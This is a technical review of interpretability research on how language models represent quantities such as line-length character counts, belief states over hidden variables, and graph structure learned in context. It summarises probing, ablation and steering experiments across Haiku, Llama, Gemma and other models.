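An attention head turns the current token's vector into a query and every earlier token's vector into a key. The larger the dot product of the query and a token's key, the more attention that token gets, and the attention adds up to 1 across tokens. The head then transforms a mixture of those tokens' vectors, weighted by attention, and adds the result to the current token's vector.

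Haiku's embeddings already contain the length of each token. Five attention heads in layer 0 do most of the initial counting. For the first few tokens of a line, each of them attends only to the previous newline. After that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe one of these heads in detail:

- For about the first four tokens, it attends to the newline and writes an estimate of 5 to 20 characters.
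- Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must contain about eight tokens. At about five characters each, including spaces, this gives a default estimate of 40.
- If the tokens it attends to are short, it shifts the estimate down towards 10 to 35. If they are long, it shifts the estimate up.

The other heads make the same kind of estimate but shift attention away from the newline at different points. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but their sum is curved. The five heads together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 combine this estimate with the token lengths again, and with 11 heads from the two layers, R² rises to 0.97.

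### Rotating one curve against another

At each newline token, Haiku also represents the width of the line that just ended, on a second curve. To compare the two curves, the researchers trained a probe for each count and each width and measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the similarity was only about 0.25 when the count equaled the width.

Some heads, called boundary heads, rotate the curves into alignment. When a boundary head turns counts into queries and widths into keys, the best-matching pairs have a cosine similarity of almost 1. In the first head examined, each count matches a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The rotation shifts all counts by about the same amount, so one head works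 for any line width.

In a simplified version, both curves are circles and each character takes up 6°. The count of 42 is at 252° and the width of 50 is at 300°. A head that rotates counts forward by 11 characters, or 66°, moves the count to 318°, which is 18° from the width, so the match is cos 18° = 0.95. The table compares this head with one that doesn't rotate the counts.

| Characters left | Match with a rotation of 11 characters | Match without rotation |
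|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 17 | 0.81 | −0.21 |

The rotating head cannot distinguish 5 characters left from 17, but the two heads together can. Gurnee and colleagues found the same ambiguity in one of Haiku's boundary heads. Haiku has sets of about three such heads, each with a different rotation. In the set they studied, one head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters are left, another's at 10 to 20, and the third's at 5 to 15. The three outputs add up to a curve on which the counts of remaining characters are evenly spaced, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

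### Deciding whether the next word fits

At about 90% of its depth, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In the aluminum prompt, 8 characters remain and the next word needs 9 with its space, which gives the point (8, 9). For "tin" the point is (8, 4). A straight line through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) separates words that are too long from words that fit.

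If the model instead added both numbers along one direction, it couldn't distinguish the point (8, 9), which requires a line break, from (13, 4), which doesn't, because both add up to 17.

Gurnee and colleagues used average activations in three dimensions to find a flat boundary of this kind, then applied it to real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a randomly chosen position where the line should break scored higher than one where it shouldn't. Some errors come from Haiku's guesses about the next word. The boundary also leaves out part of the mechanism, since many words consist of several tokens and the model must somehow take the whole word into account.

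### Changing the count

When the researchers removed the main principal components of the count averages from one early layer, Haiku became much worse at predicting newlines, but its predictions of other tokens hardly changed.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) repeated this ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. Before the ablation, the model's line breaks were off by an average of 7.6 characters at a line width of 150 characters. Removing three principal components at layer 5 increased the average error to 22.5 characters. Removing three random dimensions had no effect.

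Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for the original count and adding the average for a different one. They adjusted the count at the preceding word "also" to match. Making this change in just the six dimensions of the count subspace, over three early layers, changed whether Haiku broke the line. A similar replacement in the two dimensions for characters remaining also changed the newline prediction. These experiments show that later layers read the count from the subspace. They don't show what would happen if the counts were arranged differently, because every replacement was a point on the curve.

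In another experiment, the researchers changed the text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads also respond to the characters @@, which mark the start of a section in git diffs (listings of changes to a program's code). The researchers therefore expected @@ to disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, the heads divided their attention between the newline and @@, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break reliably.

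The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left a newline as the most likely next token. A few pairs, mostly ones common in code, disrupted the prediction much more, and the disruption correlated with how much attention the pairs drew from the counting heads. Haiku also made mistakes when asked directly to compare the lengths of two texts, one of which contained @@. Its answers suggested that it measured only the part after the @@. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because they found the weakness by studying what the heads attend to.

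### Features and geometry as two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ten features and the curve describe the same mechanism. The count can be described as a list of ten activation strengths or as a position on the curve. A boundary head can be described as a large set of weights between count features and width features, or as a rotation. They say that an explanation made only of features carries a "complexity tax" because, even if it is correct, it breaks a simple operation into many small interactions.

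The features were still necessary for finding the curve. The team first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they didn't know that Haiku represents the count and the width separately, or that it stores the width only at newlines. They made more progress with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activate or suppress which others on a given prompt. It linked a feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters to one for current counts of 35 to 50. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with known line widths.

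Crosscoders of different sizes found features with similar ranges, so the ten features aren't an arbitrary way of dividing up the curve. But the equivalence is only approximate, because some features split. Three of them covered counts of about 20 to 45. One was active for all line widths, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active when the count was close to the limit. The last two combine the count with other information, which a curve for the count alone leaves out.

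The geometric description also requires a variable that researchers can name and measure. Gurnee and colleagues used only features to explain the part of the computation that selects the word "aluminum". Researchers disagree about whether curves or features explain models better in general.

### The curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The models differed widely in how often they correctly predicted a newline:

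| Models | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | 12–20% |
| Pythia-160M | 36% |
| Pythia-410M | 64% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters and above | 61–68% |
| Gemma 2 | 71–78% |

The largest GPT-2 model is more than three times the size of Pythia-410M but did much worse. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more than size, because some models were trained on more text with fixed line widths. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and nobody has yet trained the same model with and without such text.

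In the stronger models, the average activations formed a smooth curve, and T-Tech used sparse autoencoders to find features with limited, overlapping ranges in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B. The results differed from Haiku's in two ways. Linear probes worked best in layers 3 to 18, depending on the model, and never in the first two layers. Three principal components captured 94% to 98% of the variance among the averages in every model except GPT-2, whereas capturing 95% in Haiku took six. These results are correlational because T-Tech did not intervene on the activations.

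In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, the curve made one turn about every 155 characters, suspiciously close to the experiment's line length of 150. Todd and colleagues found the same period in Llama-3.1-8B, but when they extended the lines to 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn in the three dimensions they examined. So the code for the count in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't seem to repeat with a fixed period, unlike the codes for numbers in addition.

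Todd and colleagues also tested whether a more regular helix would improve Llama's line breaks. They added a small set of trainable weights to the early layers and trained them only to move the layer 5 activations towards a chosen target, without rewarding correct line breaks. They then measured the average error on lines of up to 300 characters.

| Training target | Error in characters |
|---|---|
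| No extra training | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix, in directions found by probes | 7.3 |
| Exact count, along one direction | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix, in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix, in the three main principal components | 13.2 |
| Correct line breaks | 4.6 |

Training towards the helix nearly halved the error, but training towards a straight line worked almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from a more accurate count and only a little from the helical shape. Copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside those three dimensions.

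Removing the three main principal components badly damaged Llama's line breaks, but putting an ideal helix in those dimensions barely helped. Removing the directions in which the helix did help had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. The model clearly uses the character count, but later layers may not use it in the form of a helix, even if a helix fits the activations well.

### Counting down in other tasks

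The comparison between two curves also appears in a much larger model. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a sentence of a requested length. Three attention heads in layer 18 respond over different but overlapping ranges of distance from the end of the sentence. Their combined output is largest just before the sentence reaches its target length.

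The same heads also work when the model has to infer the length. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. The researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

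As in Haiku, the target length lies on one curve and the current position on another, and an attention head's query and key match best when the position reaches the target. The units include words, characters and DNA sequences. These results are more direct evidence for the two-curve comparison mechanism than a similar curve in another model is.

Bassi and Tomar found limits to this pattern in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. They examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Curves with overlapping features appeared only when the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens. Quantities that required combining information across positions had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. For indentation, the rotation by attention heads was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the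 Gemma models.

That rule doesn't easily explain Haiku, which combines the lengths of many tokens to get its character count and still represents the count on a curve. Haiku may differ because it was trained on more fixed-width text, or because its early heads put the count in a form that later layers can use at a single position.

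## Beliefs about hidden states and unknown quantities

Some quantities, unlike a character count, can only be estimated from the text. For example, a run of coin flips gives evidence about the coin's bias but doesn't determine it exactly. To predict such data well, a model needs something equivalent to a set of probabilities over the possible causes. Researchers call these probabilities a belief state. With artificial data, they can calculate before training what shape the belief states should form.

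### A process with three hidden states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process has a state that changes at random, and the state determines how likely each token is. An observer sees only the tokens. The main example, Mess3, has three states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step:

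- The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9, or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05.
- The resulting state produces its own letter with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

Suppose an observer knows these rules and gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next token is B, the observer updates them as follows:

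1. Allow for a change of state. The first state now has probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.773, and the others have 0.114 each.
2. Multiply by each state's probability of producing B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075). This gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009.
3. Divide by the total, 0.163, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The new belief state is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

This is Bayesian updating. In general, for a belief state η and a token x,

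η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ combines the first two steps, and the denominator is the total from the third. Order matters, since B followed by A would give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

Three probabilities that add up to 1 specify a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter maps the whole triangle into a smaller region inside it. Repeating this with every new letter produces a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller, distorted copies of itself.

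The transformer had a 64-dimensional residual stream and learned only to predict the next token. The researchers calculated the ideal observer's belief state for every input sequence, then fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations to those belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the activations. They could predict the position of every point from the rules of the process, whereas Karkada and colleagues had to measure word counts to predict the circle of months.

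### Beyond the next token

A simpler explanation for the Mess3 result is that the next-token probabilities contain the same triangle. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state, and the same formula relates B and C to the second and third states. Any model that predicts Mess3 well must therefore have some version of the fractal near its output.

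Shai and colleagues also used a process that avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Many of the 36 possible belief states therefore lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched the distances between the belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The pattern appeared only in the activations of all layers combined.

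The same team also studied sequences that each came from one of two versions of Mess3. An observer must infer both the version and its current state, so the belief state varies in five dimensions, while the next-token probabilities vary in only two. In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai report that a linear map recovered the full belief state with an R² of 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. Each version had its own fractal, which grew or shrank with that version's probability.

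These experiments are good evidence that the belief states are decodable, but they include no interventions, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the transformer performs Bayesian updates. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the task does not require the linear layout, even though training tends to produce it.

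### Five processes in one stream

Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables at once, such as the topic, the speaker and the grammar of the sentence. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) merged the outputs of five independent processes into single tokens numbered from 0 to 431. The numbering did not indicate that there were five processes.

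A model can track five processes with three hidden states each in two ways. Tracking every combination of states together takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in total. If the processes are independent, both methods predict equally well. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in activations, whereas tracking the combinations would have required 135 dimensions to reach the same threshold. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly perpendicular.

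The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Separate tracking now loses information, because the observer can't tell which tokens are noise, and this uncertainty links the five processes. The transformers still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions early in training and added more only later. They seem to be biased toward separate representations at first, even though these are somewhat less accurate.

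This evidence also comes from regression and PCA, without interventions. In addition, the belief about each process corresponds exactly to the probabilities for its next output, so the experiment can't separate beliefs from predictions the way the three-bit task does.

### Decodable beliefs that the model may not use

A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and varied how clearly the tokens revealed the state. Linear probes recovered the belief states well, but they did about equally well on untrained transformers. Predicting the belief states from the last four tokens alone worked as well or better. Recent tokens largely determine the belief state in these processes, and even an untrained transformer's activations contain information about them.

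Swapping activations between sequences is a stronger test. If the activations encode the state and the model uses it, an activation from a sequence in a different state should change the output more than one from a sequence in the same state. The table gives the difference in KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

| How clearly tokens reveal the state | R² of the probe | Extra change from a different state |
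|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.925 | 0.227 |
| Moderately | 0.849 | 0.072 |
| Barely | 0.777 | 0.002 |

In the last row, a probe can still read most of the belief state, but swapping it has almost no effect. This is partly because the four states produce similar tokens in that setting, so even an ideal observer's predictions would hardly depend on the state.

A model can also predict such sequences without a running belief. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a process with three hidden states. Its attention head gathered the most recent tokens, and its output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. The researchers also gave 12 pretrained language models sequences from 75 processes. The models' predictions generally approached the ideal observer's as the sequences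 grew longer, but no single algorithm matched the models in every setting. Intervening on a few dimensions of the activations changed the predictions. Probes could read similar information in earlier layers, but later computation did not use it.

A transformer can't apply the update rule one token at a time within a single layer, because attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* reports that the first attention layer instead performs a partial version of the update, which later layers refine. This would explain how a model could approximate Bayesian updating without following the three steps above.

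### A hidden variable in ordinary text

Researchers can't list all the hidden variables behind English text, but they can add one. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma 2 2B write text while steering it with one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours.

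Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on this text. A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the others, reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and only a little from learning the ring.

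Jerpelea also distinguishes belief geometry, the arrangement of probability distributions (such as the fractal in the triangle), from concept geometry, the arrangement of the values themselves (such as the circle of months). To examine concept geometry, Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only text before the first change so that earlier directions could not affect the result. The first two principal components showed no ring. But a circle in the correct order explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the correct order did no better than average.

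The rules that a hidden variable follows can therefore shape how a model arranges that variable's values. The same effect may produce the circle of months, since neighbouring directions on the ring also influence neighbouring passages of text. Jerpelea did not intervene on the new model's activations, so this evidence is correlational.

The search for belief states in an existing language model has been less successful. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in Gemma 2 9B and selected 13 candidates. In five of them, an activation's position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did, for at least some of the text. Steering also gave a positive result for only one of those five. Its corners seemed to represent first-, second- and third-person text, but position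 was the better predictor only near the corners, not in the middle, where the model would be uncertain. Its steering score of 0.42 was not much higher than the 0.36 of the best randomly chosen group of features.

### Inferring a distribution from random numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has one token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be compared directly with that distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely.

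The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In each case the activations formed a smooth curve, and the two curves were perpendicular. Both curves lie on a larger surface on which both quantities vary. Adding a shift along each curve did not give the right activation when both quantities changed, so the surface isn't the sum of the two curves.

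The position on this surface changes as the model reads, much as models can form a map of a graph that only the prompt describes. In one experiment, the mean of the source's numbers jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions soon followed. The spread of the predictions grew at first, then returned to normal after about 300 tokens, and the activations moved along a corresponding path from one region to the other. When the source kept switching between the two means, the model adapted faster each time.

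An ideal observer who assumed that the source never changes would adapt much more slowly. Three hundred numbers after the switch, its predicted mean would be

(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 = 392

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't behave like this observer. The model could still be approximately Bayesian, since an observer who expected occasional changes would also give less weight to the old numbers.

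### A feature that is a whole function

An ordinary probe reads one number from an activation, such as the estimated mean. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, propose that some features are whole functions, which they call feature fields. A belief about the mean, for example, could assign a value to every possible mean. Linear field probing reads such a function with a family of probes:

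f(μ) = h · Ψ(μ)

Here h is the activation, and Ψ(μ) is the probe direction for the value μ. With h fixed, varying μ traces out the function.

The arrangement of the probe directions limits which functions the model can represent linearly. Suppose the unknown quantity is an angle θ and the probe directions form a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). An activation (a, b) then represents the function a cos θ + b sin θ, which has only one peak. The activation (1, 0) favours 0°, and (−1, 0) favours 180°. Their average is (0, 0), which represents a flat function, so "either 0° or 180°" has the same representation as no information. The model needs more dimensions to represent two peaks.

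Sarfati and colleagues trained probes for nine values of the mean, from 300 to 700. The probes identified the right value 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. Neighbouring values had similar probe directions, and a probe trained to separate two nearby values worked less well further along the curve. The accuracy at the first layer is weak evidence of a belief, since an attention head can, in one step, average the earlier numbers.

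### Steering the mean

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 by changing activations at the last layer. One method moved the activations in a straight line by adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. This brought the predicted mean to 500 but made the spread much larger than the intended 100. Moving the activations along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100.

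The success of the curve is not surprising, because it passes through the average activation for a mean of 500. At that point the method inserts an activation that already produces the desired output, as Wurgaft and colleagues did when their route around the week reached a weekday. The failure of the straight line is more informative. The logits of an exact normal distribution are, apart from a constant,

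−(x − μ)² / 2σ²

Averaging these logits for means of 300 and 700 gives a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same σ. If we ignore the rescaling of activations just before the output, a model could therefore store the mean along a straight line there without this side effect, but Llama does not seem to do so.

When the researchers steered with the probe directions, a fixed direction again changed the spread, while a direction that followed the family of probes kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500. All these interventions are causal evidence that the activations control the output distribution. Because they act at the last layer, they provide little evidence about how earlier layers compute the estimate.

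An independent reproduction posted in May 2026 recovered the curves, the response to the switch and the advantage of steering along the curve. In the original study, directions interpolated between two trained probes closely matched the trained probe for the value in between, but the match was much weaker in the reproduction, even with the original code. The probes also appeared to need fewer dimensions at the last layer, but the reproduction found that this drop vanished with a different training method, so it was at least partly a product of the probes.

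### What "belief" means in these studies

A belief about the mean includes both an estimate and how uncertain that estimate is. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, the estimate is uncertain by about 100/√100 = 10. After 10,000 numbers, it is uncertain by about 1. The spread of the next number is about 100 in both cases. Sarfati and colleagues measured the mean and spread of the model's predictions, so the curves encode a distribution over the next number. These measurements don't establish that the model separately represents its uncertainty about the mean.

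In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a language model after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening a story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. Linear probes predicted the ratings from activations recorded before any question, and adding a "happiness" direction to the activations shifted the ratings for the rest of the story. But the researchers used the average of the possible ratings, so a 5 could mean a confident 5 or an even split between 0 and 10.

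Experiments with hidden Markov models come closer to measuring beliefs, because the probes recover probabilities over hidden states, and these differ from the next-token probabilities. Philosophers usually require more than this before they call a representation a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations by their standard of correctness, which is that a belief is defective if it is false. A model that continues a fairy tale may need to represent that a dragon is in the cave, and that representation is useful even though dragons don't exist.

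*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for counting a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. The decoded belief states in the Mess3 experiments are accurate. Their probabilities add up to 1, but this is weak evidence of coherence, because a linear map fitted to probabilities that add up to 1 will also produce values that add up to 1. Uniformity is hard to test in a network trained on only one kind of sequence. Testing whether the model uses the representation requires interventions, which most of these studies lack.

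In most of this research, "belief" means an encoded probability distribution or, in the story experiments, an average rating. A stronger test would be to change the representation of a hidden state and check whether the model's answers to direct questions about that state change along with its predictions.

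## Graphs and rules learned inside a prompt

A model's representations can also take on a shape that exists only in the prompt. The mean and spread of a list of random numbers were one example. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the prompt to define how ordinary words relate to one another. They chose these relations themselves, so they knew which regularity the shape of the representations should reflect.

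### A random walk over words

Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4 × 4 grid. A random walk starts at one word and repeatedly steps to a word directly above, below, left or right of the current one. The prompt is just the list of words visited, and the model has to predict the next one.

A 2 × 2 grid works the same way. Suppose "apple" and "bird" are in the top row, with "sand" below "apple" and "milk" below "bird". One possible walk is

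apple bird milk bird apple sand milk sand apple

The next word after "apple" must be "bird" or "sand". It can't be "milk", which is diagonal to "apple". The accuracy score is the total probability the model gives to valid next words, so a model that gives "bird" 50%, "sand" 40% and "milk" 10% scores 0.9.

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B walks of up to 1,400 words through a grid of 16 words, averaged the recent activations for each word at layer 26, and plotted the averages using PCA. With enough context, the 16 points formed the same grid. When the prompt instead listed neighbouring pairs from a ring of words, the points formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as they were in the ring used for the prompt.

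The model learns the grid slowly. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Andy Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reproduced the experiment and found that accuracy reached about 0.9 after roughly 1,000 words, when the walk had crossed each of the grid's 24 links about 40 times. In the original experiments, accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. The turning point came later for larger grids, scaling as a power law with grid size.

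Words' usual meanings can compete with the relations given in the prompt. When Park and colleagues arranged the weekdays around a ring in shuffled order, the calendar circle stayed in the first two principal components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first but soon stopped doing so, and eventually they followed the new order. The directions along which activations vary most therefore do not always determine the answer.

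### Energy on a graph

Park and colleagues measured how well the activations fit the graph with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. This energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The researchers concluded that the model first learns the structure and can then make valid predictions. They suggest that the model does something equivalent to minimising the energy.

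The energy would be zero if every word had the same activation, but the activations then couldn't distinguish the words. The researchers prove that if the activations minimise the energy while staying spread out in several directions, their first two principal components are the slowest waves on the graph. Waves of this kind also produce the circle of months and the map of places from word counts. The cosine similarity between the measured components and the predicted waves was about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for a hexagonal grid.

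However, any process that makes neighbouring words more similar will lower the energy, so the decline doesn't show that the model is searching for a minimum.

### Averaging with the previous word

Arditi proposes a simpler process based on previous-token heads, which are attention heads that copy information from each token to the next. In a random walk on the graph, the previous word is always a neighbour, so every activation for "apple" contains some information from "bird" or "sand", and the average activation for "apple" contains some from both.

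The 2 × 2 grid shows why this is enough to produce the shape. Give each word its own perpendicular direction of length 1, so that any two words are √2, or 1.41, apart. Now add to each word the average of its two neighbours. With coordinates in the order apple, bird, milk, sand, the result is:

- apple: (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5)
- bird: (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0)
- milk: (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5)
- sand: (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1)

Neighbours are now 1 apart, while diagonal pairs are still 1.41 apart, so the four words form a flat square. If we count each link once, the energy has fallen from 8 to 4. Arditi did the same calculation with 16 random vectors, and one round of averaging produced a clear 4 × 4 grid.

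The four words form a loop, like the four seasons, and the same waves describe them. Averaging leaves the two slow waves unchanged and cancels the fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1). *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) proves a more general result for a simplified transformer with many layers. It assumes that the current word determines which earlier words each layer attends to. The activations for each word then settle as the context grows, and the remaining error at position k is at most a constant divided by √k. Repeated averaging across layers favours slow waves.

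This could explain why the grid takes so long to appear even though previous-token heads work from the start, a problem Arditi acknowledges. The assumption about attention covers more than 70% of the attention connections that Yang and colleagues measured in real models, but their theory doesn't explain why models attend this way.

Previous-token heads also help the model predict the next word. They form an induction circuit with induction heads, which find the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. If "apple bird" appeared earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, every such prediction is valid. Arditi tested the explanation by setting the outputs of the strongest heads of each type to zero.

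| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid still visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Yes |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No |

Removing 32 random heads only reduced accuracy to about 0.85. Without the induction heads, the model still had a grid but performed badly, so the grid alone isn't enough to solve the task.

Park and colleagues argued against copying because the model's accuracy curve didn't match that of a program that answers perfectly once it has seen the current word once or twice. That comparison rules out perfect copying, but a copying circuit that becomes more reliable with each repetition could still produce the slow start and later rise in accuracy.

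### Does the model use the grid?

Park and colleagues also moved the last word's activation to another word's position in the first two principal components. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the intervention. Moving the activation in three components raised this to 68%.

In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome removed a three-dimensional subspace containing the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. With the 32 strongest "copy heads" already removed, removing the subspace as well reduced accuracy from 28% to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how the heads solve the task, not a by-product.

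That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that the model uses the grid as a map. In the 2 × 2 example, a word's position on the square depends on its own direction and those of its neighbours. Removing the square therefore removes information about which word is present and which words are its neighbours, and an induction circuit may also need that information.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B combines copying with a representation of the whole graph. They mixed walks over a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both graphs in perpendicular subspaces. They say copying alone would have blended the two graphs. But averaging could also produce perpendicular subspaces, because PCA can separate two patterns that vary in different directions even if one process produced both.

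The researchers then patched the last activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. Patching in late layers made the model more likely to predict grid neighbours, even for pairs that never appeared in the ring prompt. This is weak evidence against copying, because those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt, and the patch could have carried over an answer the model copied there.

Their steering experiment is more convincing. They steered the model on ring prompts using the average difference between grid and ring activations from other prompts. This recovered 45% of the difference in the model's preference for grid over ring neighbours, while random directions and shuffled labels had almost no effect. Steering worked much less well for pairs missing from the prompt, so Kowalyshyn and colleagues also think copying remains important.

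### Steering across a surface

A grid has two coordinates, so researchers can test whether steering can change one without changing the other. Wurgaft and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder (a grid with two opposite edges joined). As with the weekday curves, they fitted one smooth surface to the activations and another to the outputs. The grid's activation surface bulged like part of a sphere, because a random walk visits the inner words more often than the outer ones.

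Distances along the two surfaces had a correlation of 0.99 for both graphs. When straight-line distances between activations were used instead, their correlation with distances along the output surface was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. As with letters and ages, some of this agreement comes from the method. Straight-line distances between perfect predictions would not reproduce the grid, because diagonal words share valid next words and adjacent words never do. In the 2 × 2 grid, for example, the diagonal words "apple" and "milk" have the same valid next words.

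Steering an activation along one coordinate of the surface changed the predictions smoothly in that direction and left the other coordinate nearly fixed. Straight-line steering again made the predictions jump. These results don't depend on comparing distances, but they don't settle how the model solves the task, because neighbour averaging could produce such a surface too.

### Using the graph for another task

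*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B could use a map of a graph for more than predicting the next step of a walk. The models reliably continued a walk that was at the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply, although their activations reflected the graph about equally well in both cases.

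In a second test, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4 × 4 grid, they were right about 40% of the time at best. For a rule that moves only one row, guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would be right 33% of the time. For the two-row rule, 40% is well above random guessing among 16 words, so the models made some use of the structure. But when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so difficulty with the rules explains only part of the failure.

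The activations for words in the examples also reflected the grid less accurately than those for words in the walk. Neighbour averaging would explain this, because a word in an example no longer follows one of its neighbours. Induction circuits would also explain the first result. They look up the current token, and a new reply begins with formatting tokens rather than a word from the walk.

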